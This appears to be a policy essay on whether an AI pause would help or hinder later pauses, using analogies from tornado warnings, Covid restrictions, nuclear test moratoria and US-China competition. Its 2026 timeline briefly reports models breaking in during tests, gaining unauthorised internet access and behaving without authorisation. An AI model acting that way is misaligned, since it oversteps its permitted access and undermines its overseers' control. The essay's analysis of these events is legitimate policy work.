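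| Computer advised salt if the chance of freezing was at least | False alarms | Freezes missed, of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, with the chance of freezing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students were less willing to follow the advice when false alarms were very frequent, but also when it missed most of the freezes. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Telling students the chance of freezing clearly improved their decisions and their compliance. Trust was also higher, at 2.8 compared with 2.4 on a six-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance.

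The false-alarm effect is probably real but modest and easy to miss. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the ratio forecasters usually use misrepresents the number of false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true and 35% described a warning given without good reason. Advocates of an AI pause would want people to see the pause as the first kind.

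### What weather can't show about a pause

A warning doesn't change whether a tornado strikes, so forecasters can check the next day whether it was correct. Studies of tornado warnings can therefore measure how people respond to false alarms. An AI pause is meant to prevent harm, so an uneventful pause might be a success, and nobody can check it in the same way.

People in tornado country hear many warnings and can learn, perhaps without noticing, what share of them are false alarms, which nobody can learn from a single AI pause. Each household decides whether to shelter, usually for less than an hour, while a few executives and officials decide whether to pause AI, after hearing from lobbyists. Studies of tornado warnings are therefore better evidence about whether the public would believe a second AI warning than about whether anyone would act on it.

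Tornado warnings also differ from an AI pause in who bears the cost. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. That is less than $10 a year per American, too little to motivate a campaign against the weather service. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. If an AI pause cost the same $2.7 billion, most of it would fall on a few companies, which already employ lobbyists.

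People can also tire of accurate warnings. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used the movements of millions of mobile phones to study how civilians responded to air-raid alerts. People sought shelter quickly at first, but their response weakened over time. The study found that the decline was greatest when people had been living under a long state of emergency, and that it did not happen because they had learned how reliable the alerts were. The researchers estimate that sustained attention could have prevented a further 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later periods. Frequent AI pauses might tire people in the same way, even if each pause was justified.

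### Covid and willingness to accept restrictions again

Government restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic are the best recent example of people living through one emergency measure and then facing another. They affected almost everyone, so they tested public patience more harshly than a pause in AI training would.

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) used surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries, and data on movement and policy in 124 countries, from March to December 2020. Mask wearing, which is a small burden and becomes a habit, rose steadily. Physical distancing, which is a larger burden, declined. But the decline slowed over time and there were small rebounds, so people did not simply run out of patience.

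Researchers disagree about how widespread this fatigue was. Taylor, Rachor and Asmundson (2022), in *Who develops pandemic fatigue?*, found that only 8% of 5,812 American and Canadian adults reported distancing less and less over the previous year. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* treats fatigue as weariness and a loss of motivation, and tracks it in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. In an experiment with 1,584 people, increasing this loss of motivation reduced their intention to follow health advice.

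Support for pandemic restrictions changed with the level of danger at least as much as with the passage of time. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* reports on 20,475 people in the Netherlands, surveyed six times between December 2020 and March 2022. Their support for most measures broadly rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy, while their behaviour mostly stayed stable.

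England's lockdowns are a more direct test of how repetition affects public support. YouGov polls found that 93% of Britons supported the first in March 2020. In England, about 72% supported the second, that November, and 85% supported the third, in January 2021, when a new variant of the virus was filling hospitals. Most of the lost support returned when the danger was obvious. But all three lockdowns were responses to the same pandemic, and nobody knows how many people would accept another for a new disease.

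The length of a restriction may affect public support more than its severity. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which the public found a longer lockdown much less acceptable, while the lockdown's extent made little difference. People in a Spanish survey were also less willing to accept longer confinement. If the same is true of AI, a short, broad pause might lose its supporters less goodwill than a long, narrow one.

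### Laws against the next restriction

Most people were still broadly willing to accept restrictions, but many American politicians made new ones harder to impose. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public-health powers. In March 2023, the Washington Post put the number at 30 or more, nearly all with Republican legislatures.

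The laws were of several kinds, and some states passed more than one. In Kaiser Health News's count:

- At least 16 states limited health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation, and some gave that power to legislators or local politicians.
- At least 17 banned requirements to be vaccinated against Covid or show proof of it, or made them easier to avoid.
- At least nine banned or limited orders to wear masks.

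Other changes concerned how long an emergency could last. In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. A campaign group called Unlock Michigan collected several hundred thousand signatures to repeal a 1945 law that the state's governor had used for her Covid orders. The legislature approved the repeal that July, and the governor could not veto it under the state's rules for such petitions. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, offered one to limit emergency powers.

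This is unusually strong evidence that a first measure can obstruct a second. Legislators wrote laws that named the powers officials had just used, and gave the recent restrictions as their reason. But the burden of the restrictions doesn't explain which states passed these laws. North Dakota never ordered its residents to stay at home and required masks for only about two months, yet its legislators overrode the governor's veto to bar state officials from requiring masks. Party politics and long-standing distrust of government probably determined where anger at the restrictions led to laws.

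Such laws can remain in force when the danger returns. Full hospitals can restore the public's trust in warnings within weeks, but repealing a law takes a majority of legislators. Arkansas banned most mask requirements in spring 2021. As cases rose in August, Governor Asa Hutchinson said he regretted signing the ban and asked legislators to let schools require masks. They refused, and a judge blocked the law. Idaho's 2025 law went further than the earlier ones by barring most businesses, as well as governments, from requiring vaccines and other medical treatments.

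An unpopular AI pause could provoke a law of this kind. Legislators might require congressional approval for any halt longer than a month, or forbid states from limiting AI training at all. An approval requirement would still allow a second pause and might make it better considered, but could also make it come too late.

### What Covid left for the next pandemic

Despite these laws, the pandemic left the world much better equipped in some respects. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Developing a vaccine usually takes many years. The US government's Operation Warp Speed had paid companies to begin manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Manufacturers now know how to design messenger RNA vaccines and produce them on a huge scale, and many cities test sewage for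 viruses.

Lockdowns delayed many infections until people could get vaccinated. A pause in AI training could similarly give researchers more time to work on safety. Their research would remain valuable even if the pause was unpopular, because scientists can use the resulting methods without public support for the pause.

Politics can still damage these gains. In August 2025 the US health department began to cancel 22 projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, though the technique had been the clearest success of the pandemic. The next American pandemic response will probably have better tools but weaker legal powers than the last one. Better vaccines may be enough against a slow-spreading virus, but a fast and deadly one might require restrictions before any vaccine exists. Advocates of an AI pause who mainly want time for research have less reason to worry about a backlash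 than those who see the pause as practice for a stricter one.

### The ridicule of GPT-2

AI's own well-known false alarm came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version but held back the full model, training data and training code because people might use the model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI slowed the model's release but did not stop its research.

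Many researchers mocked the decision. Newspapers reported that the model was "too dangerous" to release, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. In August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model. When OpenAI released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

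OpenAI had been more careful than the headlines suggested. It had called its decision an experiment and expected to discuss it again after six months. But it hadn't said how likely serious misuse was, so readers had no estimate to help them judge whether the excitement was justified. By the Bayesian argument, nine months without much misuse should have been weak evidence against a warning that misuse was possible, but strong evidence against the claim many people thought they had heard, that the model was certain to cause harm.

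The ridicule did not stop developers from restricting later models. In 2020 OpenAI let customers use GPT-3, the next model, over the internet but did not publish the model itself. Fear of misuse was one reason, but this also let OpenAI charge for access, so it is weak evidence that the earlier caution made later restrictions more likely. When Anthropic delayed the general release of a model in 2026, its critics could easily compare the case to GPT-2.

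That comparison can support either side. Nothing terrible followed the release of GPT-2, and a company that warns about its own product also advertises how powerful it is. On the other hand, machine-written spam and fake articles did become common once models improved, so OpenAI's warning was more premature than wrong. But people who remember a warning as silly may not check whether it later came true.

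### What limits the damage

Advocates can protect themselves before a pause begins by giving a numerical estimate of how likely they think a disaster is. The road-salting experiment suggests that people can use such estimates and may respond better to them than to advice alone. Observers can also use an estimate to judge how surprised to be by a quiet period. It would also help if advocates said what a pause is likely to reveal if the danger is real, because researchers can report on that within months, even if a disaster is too unlikely for its absence to show whether anyone judged the risk well.

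Published findings can then separate a reasonable alarm from a careless one. Suppose researchers use a six-month pause to test whether models try to deceive their inspectors. If some do, the public learns of a danger that existed but did no harm. If a thorough search finds nothing, the researchers should publish that too and consider ending the pause early, as biologists relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA when the evidence was reassuring. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the warning and its source. South Carolina's experience suggests that someone other than the people who ordered the pause should report the results. Without a trusted explanation, people may hesitate at the next alarm. Nautilus reported that after repeated false alarms from an emergency siren in Carnation,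 Washington, a resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, even though waiting was probably a mistake.

A slowdown is unlikely to provoke a mass backlash like the one against Covid restrictions if people can go on using existing models. The cost would then fall on AI companies, chip makers and their investors, who can organise more easily than restaurant owners could during the pandemic. In 2025, before any government had imposed a pause, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections.

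Organisers could reduce this opposition by paying for some of the idle computing time and using it for safety research. This would make the pause more expensive for taxpayers, but each would bear only a small share of the cost, as people do with tornado warnings.

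## Rivals, leads and trust

A company that pauses alone may lose money and some of its lead over rivals, leaving it with a smaller lead to give up in a later pause. A pause can also change how much rivals trust one another. If they all pause, each has some reason to expect the others to keep to a longer pause, but if one breaks the pause, the others may refuse to stop again.

### Small concessions and costly ones

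In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood described how the United States and the Soviet Union could wind down the arms race without trusting each other first. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side goes first:

1. It announces a series of small concessions, explains their purpose and invites the other side to respond in kind.
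2. It makes the first concession on the announced date, whatever the other side has promised, and in a form that the other side can check.
3. It keeps enough weapons to retaliate, so no single concession puts it in serious danger.
4. If the other side responds, it makes a larger concession. If the other side takes advantage, it answers firmly, but only enough to restore the balance.

Osgood wanted the first side to continue for a while without any response, because the other side would probably suspect a trick.

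The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this suspicion in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, each country knows its own aims but not its rival's. If its rival cooperates, a trustworthy country prefers to cooperate too, while an untrustworthy one prefers to cheat. The small example below uses invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better for the country.

| Outcome | Trustworthy country | Untrustworthy country |
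| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| It races while its rival pauses | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a trustworthy country thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is trustworthy and will pause. If it must decide on the whole pause at once, pausing gives it 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average, and racing gives it 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. So it races, and two trustworthy countries with these doubts would race each other even though both would do better if they both paused.

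Now suppose they split the pause into two equal parts, with half of each payoff at stake in each part. A trustworthy country pauses in the first part, and pauses in the second only if both countries paused in the first. In the sums below, the numbers in brackets are the payoffs from the two parts.

| | Pauses in the first part | Races in the first part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy country | 0.3 × (1.5 + 1.5) + 0.7 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.25 | 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.15 |
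| Untrustworthy country | 0.3 × (1.5 + 2) + 0.7 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.40 | 0.3 × (2 + 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.45 |

The trustworthy country does better by pausing and the untrustworthy one by racing, so each country's choice in the first part shows whether it is trustworthy. Two trustworthy countries can then safely complete the pause. If the first part carried only a quarter of the stakes, an untrustworthy country would gain by pausing and cheating later, so its pause would be little evidence of trustworthiness. If the first part carried three quarters, even a trustworthy country would not risk pausing. With these numbers, the first part has to carry between about 47% and 60% of the stakes.

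Osgood designed his first concessions to be safe, and Kydd's model implies that very safe concessions persuade hardly anyone. A company that pauses for two weeks when it has little to lose therefore gives its rivals little reason to trust that it would keep to a longer pause.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

Nuclear testing offers the fullest record of rivals pausing, resuming and pausing again. By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from open-air tests was reaching milk supplies, and people in many countries were protesting. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and invited others to follow. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had already planned. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, starting when talks on a test ban opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union resumed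 testing that autumn. After two more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Talks on a test ban stalled over inspections. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It must have been preparing for months while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April.

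The yearly counts come from Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Other countries | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 |

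The moratorium did not reduce the number of tests overall. From 1958 to 1962 the average was about 74 a year, more than in 1957. Governments hurried to test before the moratorium began, and weapons laboratories kept designing bombs while it lasted, so they had many new designs to test afterwards.

### From a partial ban to a full one

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, but they still could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. This was close to what Osgood had recommended. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under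 water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors.

Testing continued underground at a faster rate. The Arms Control Association's figures add up to 600 tests by the end of 1963 and 1,456 since. The United States carried out 347 tests up to then and 683 afterwards. France and China did not sign the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

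In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test underground weapons of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. The limit hardly affected the number of tests worldwide, which was 55 in 1974 and 54 in 1977.

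Some countries also stopped nuclear testing without getting anything in return. Britain halted its tests from 1965 to 1974, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, while the United States and the Soviet Union continued. On 6 August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and asked the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished another series of tests. In 1986 the United States carried out 14 tests and the Soviet Union none. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, soon after another American test, and carried out 23 tests that year.

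Gorbachev had followed Osgood's advice fairly closely. He announced the halt publicly, invited a response and extended the halt several times without getting one. The halt didn't persuade the Reagan administration, which wanted to continue testing new weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. But it helped weaken the American argument that nobody could check Soviet compliance. In 1986 Soviet officials let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near their main test site, and two years later the governments measured explosions at each other's sites.

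The next Soviet moratorium had a better reception. Protests in Kazakhstan led to the closure of the Semipalatinsk test site in August 1991, and Gorbachev announced the moratorium that October. In 1992 the US Congress passed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton later extended. The last US test was on 23 September 1992. Talks on a comprehensive test ban began in Geneva in 1994, but the conference required consensus and ended without reaching it in August 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). Supporters took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September.

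The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still has no legal force, because all 44 countries listed in it must ratify it first. By November 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, including only 35 of the 44, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, there have been fewer than 12 tests in three decades, the treaty organisation's head told the UN, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

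Mutual restraint on nuclear testing is now weaker. In early 2026 US officials accused China of a very small test in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, and inspectors can't visit the site at short notice until the test-ban treaty enters into force, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains. President Trump has threatened to resume US testing "on an equal basis". Russia's representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency warned in November that Moscow would answer any US test in kind, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. He also said that countries must keep to their voluntary moratoriums. More than three decades of mutual restraint have not removed suspicions of cheating, but among the countries whose ratification the treaty still needs, only North Korea has openly tested since 1998.

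### Did the moratorium help or hurt?

There is decent evidence that the Soviet resumption of nuclear testing in 1961 damaged trust. In March 1962 Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret, and argued that American laboratories could not keep their best scientists waiting for tests that might never happen. The US military chiefs supported the 1963 treaty only on conditions that included keeping the country ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. American officials still cited 1961 when they rejected Gorbachev's halt to testing in the 1980s.

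But the same governments signed a treaty less than two years after the moratorium collapsed. The collapse seems to have made Americans insist on better terms, not refuse all agreements. By the 1980s the US government had other reasons to test, and the collapse may also have been a convenient argument for doing so. When those reasons weakened after the Cold War, the United States accepted another voluntary moratorium.

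The case that the testing moratorium led to a verifiable treaty is weaker than the timing makes it seem. The moratorium began at the same time as the Geneva talks, in which negotiators worked through the problems of monitoring, and a year's halt gave Eisenhower a way to start those talks. But scientists from both sides had already met to discuss monitoring in the summer of 1958, while testing continued, so a pause was not essential for that work. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a draft of a partial ban that resembled the treaty signed in 1963. That treaty was easy to verify mainly because negotiators had left out underground tests.

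A third explanation is that the partial ban weakened public pressure for a full one. IPPNW, an international organisation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, credits protests about health and the environment with bringing about the 1963 treaty. Once testing moved underground, far less fallout reached people, and they had less reason to protest. A full ban took another 33 years. This would be crowding out, and it fits the test counts better than the other two explanations.

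However, a full ban probably would not have passed soon even without the partial one. The dispute over inspections had blocked a full ban for years, and weapons laboratories on both sides wanted to keep testing. IPPNW notes that pressure for a full ban continued. The partial ban probably weakened a public campaign that had only a modest chance of winning a full ban soon. An AI rule that kept frightening models away from the public while companies continued to build them could weaken public pressure in a similar way.

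A joint halt can also protect the leader's advantage. The United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and China 45. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expected other countries to respond to full US tests with their own and use them to catch up. The moratorium therefore preserves the American lead in knowledge.

### What six weeks costs

Suppose an AI company is three months, or 13 weeks, ahead of its nearest American rival. If it delays its work by six weeks, the length of a delay by Anthropic in 2026, while the rival continues at full speed, its lead falls to seven weeks. A second delay of the same length leaves one week, and a third puts the company behind. The table applies the same arithmetic to other leads.

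| Lead before any delay | Share spent by one six-week delay | Six-week delays before the lead runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 69% | 1 |
| 3 months | 46% | 2 |
| 4 months | 35% | 2 |
| 6.5 months | 21% | 4 |
| 13.5 months | 10% | 9 |

These figures hold only if the delay stops all progress and the lead does not recover. A company that delays only a release may lose customers but keep most of its technical lead. American companies have similar access to chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so one that loses its lead has little reason to expect it back, which makes full delays harder to repeat. In its 2026 safety policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, leaving itself the option to continue if it had no significant lead.

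Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, describes a plan to save the whole lead for one "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. Such a pause would be hard to plan because nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is. If people underestimate the danger and wait too long, they may never use the lead.

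Decision-makers may also never think their lead is large enough to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans judge the race partly by China's electricity supply, engineers and data, even though these advantages matter little to the gap between the best models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If leaders think like this, any pause that visibly narrows the gap will make it harder to win support for another pause, even if the remaining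 lead is large.

### How far behind China would be on its own

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI. It estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

The smaller estimate relies mostly on Epoch AI, a research organisation that compares models' scores on many tests. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The larger estimate is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months.

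Chinese companies recover part of this through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The think tank estimated that distillation was worth about 6.5 months, based on experiments with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and other limited evidence. Subtracting that from 13 months leaves 6.5, close to the gap that Epoch measured. ChinaTalk adds the same benefit to the measured gap to estimate how far behind China would be without distillation.

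ChinaTalk cautions that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary a good deal. Epoch measures the gap from public release dates, but American companies often keep models private for months, so ChinaTalk suspects the true gap is about two months longer. Chinese companies also benefit from published ideas, stolen secrets and training materials that become cheaper with time. ChinaTalk therefore thinks following American companies saves Chinese ones somewhat more than 6.5 months. With both adjustments, China would be at least 15 months behind if it worked independently.

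Others have reached similar conclusions. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. But the estimates rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

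### Why an American slowdown might cost less than its length

If Chinese companies rely on American models to improve, they will also slow down when American companies stop producing new ones. Suppose China is 6.5 months behind and the United States stops for six months. The American lead would shrink to half a month if Chinese companies continued at full speed, and to 3.5 months if they advanced at half speed. The remaining lead would probably be somewhere in between, because Chinese companies could still learn from the latest American models released before the pause.

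Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI measure how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now, which is slightly misleading for judging how long the United States could pause before China caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long China will take to reach today's American level. That could take much longer than 6.5 months if Chinese progress slowed during the pause.

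How much of the American lead a slowdown uses up also depends on what American companies stop doing. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Delays to public releases might not reduce it at all. If learning from American models saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold each model back for six more months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The lead could even grow if American companies kept using the unreleased models for their own research.

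Cutting computing power may also cost less than people expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead and each doubling is worth the same, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. A lasting limit that halved American computing power would then cost roughly three months of lead, not half of it. (This ignores any benefits of following, which might change as well.)

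The US lead over China may also recover after a pause. If American companies still had many more chips, they would tend to pull ahead again until the benefits China gets from following offset that advantage. The lead could then allow more than one pause. How soon it was large enough for another would depend on how quickly the gap reopened and whether China had obtained more chips in the meantime. In the year before December 2026, rented chips abroad supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. New US controls target both sources. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months.

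A long American pause could weaken this effect, because Chinese companies could learn to work independently. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already told his AI researchers not to distil other companies' models, partly because copying might never let them take the lead, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If a first pause convinced more Chinese companies of this, they might slow down less during a second one. A shorter pause would give them less time to adapt.

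Dependence on American work also makes Chinese restraint hard to interpret. If Chinese progress slows during an American pause, American officials can't easily tell whether China is cooperating or has run out of American work to copy. China, in turn, could doubt that the pause shows good faith if the United States keeps most of its lead. Neither would learn much about whether to trust the other with a stricter pause. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to hold in September 2026 would help more if each side promised to give up something it valued, in a way the other could check.

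### Compute overhang

A pause in training doesn't necessarily stop factories from making chips or researchers from inventing more efficient methods. Unused capacity can build up, which people who study AI call a compute overhang. It would let companies catch up quickly once a limit lapses. Astral Codex Ten gives this overhang as a reason to oppose a simple six-month pause, because a sudden jump may replace gradual progress, which lets people fix problems as they appear.

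How much delay remains after a pause in AI training depends on whether growth in computing power and improvements in methods also stop. In a hypothetical example, available computing power normally grows 2.25-fold a year, and better methods make it three times as productive each year. Together, these raise effective computing power about 2.6-fold in six months. The table shows how much of this gain companies would have built up after a six-month halt in training, and how much delay would remain if they could use it immediately.

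| What continues during the halt | Increase in effective computing power | Lasting delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | 6 months |
| Chip production only | 1.5-fold | 3.5 months |
| Chip production, and methods at half speed | 2-fold | 1.7 months |
| Chip production and methods at full speed | 2.6-fold | None |

Companies could not use it all immediately, because training a large model takes months and they would have to test their new methods at scale. Researchers would also find fewer methods if they couldn't run large experiments. But Epoch AI's work on how rivals imitate one another suggests that ideas can spread even without much computing power. According to Epoch, a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

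A large overhang could make a later slowdown harder by leaving officials less time to react, or more likely if a sudden jump frightened them. But if they learned from the first pause that pausing leads to sudden jumps, they might choose other measures the next time. Critics could argue that the pause had made AI more dangerous, even if it had also given researchers time to make it safer.

The proposed hardwired pause would keep the overhang small by restricting chips as well as training. Lifting the limits in steps would also help. But Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that this would be difficult if some countries did not join, because political pressure to lift the limits would grow as those countries caught up. Some supporters wanted lasting restrictions, under which companies would never be free to use the whole overhang at once.

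The scope of the original pause also matters more than it did in 2023. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 but would use 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, the share for later training would rise from about 5% to 55%. A pause on pretraining alone would now leave most of this work untouched. Companies would keep improving their existing models, which would make the jump after the pause smaller but also weaken the slowdown itself.

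A company that keeps buying chips and improving its methods during its own pause builds up an overhang, which it can use to catch up quickly afterwards. It may therefore lose less of its lead than the length of the pause suggests. If nothing accumulates, there is no sudden jump, but the company loses more ground to any rival that kept going. A critic who expects a huge jump after a unilateral pause should therefore also expect the company to lose less of its lead.

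## The record of AI slowdowns from 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to early 2026, people repeatedly asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models, but the companies continued. Then, within about five months, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic delayed training its next model. The table lists the main calls, pledges and slowdowns.

| Date | Measure | Trigger | Scope | Length and outcome |
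| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a pause | Competition between developers, just after GPT-4's release | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Asked for at least six months; no leading developer stopped |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Its new safety policy | Its own development | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
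| February to June 2026 | Anthropic's hold on Mythos | Danger to the public | General release | About four months |
| June 2026 | US suspension of foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable 5 | Security concerns | Use of two finished models | Limited who could use them |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's offer to slow or stop if rivals did too | Prospect of AI that improves itself | All leading developers | Needed a way to check on rivals |
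| July 2026 | Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Concern about the speed of development | Frontier AI companies | Had no force of its own |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI's summer pauses | Attack on Hugging Face; hacking ability of a new model | Some internal use of models; some reinforcement learning training | Two weeks for most of the training; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's summer pauses | Break-ins by its models during tests | Outside hacking tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
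| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI's second training pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Public release planned for October | OpenAI called off the release |
| 22 November 2026 | Pachocki's proposal for common limits | Weak ability to understand and monitor AI | All frontier developers | Proposal only |
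| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic's announcement of a training delay | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic's waiting period | Danger of AI that improves itself | Use of new models to build their successors | 14 days for each model |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's proposed legal wait | The same danger | All frontier developers | 60 to 90 days; proposal only |

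### From a letter to the first halts in training

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published the 2023 letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including some leading AI researchers. No pause followed, so the episode is not evidence of how one pause affects later ones. But the failed call did not prevent other calls for a pause, or the real pauses three years later.

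In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause its own development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It removed the promise in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the removal to Time by saying that a unilateral commitment no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, 2026).

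In June Anthropic offered to slow down or stop if other leading developers did the same and everyone could check that they had. It thought that if one company stopped alone, almost nothing would change except which company was in the lead, according to Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей*. The US government's measure that month was much narrower, because it concerned who could use two existing Anthropic models.

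The employees' letter in July may have influenced how executives talked. Two months later, Dario Amodei titled his essay on slowing down *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is nearly the letter's title. The similarity is only weak evidence that the letter led any company to slow down.
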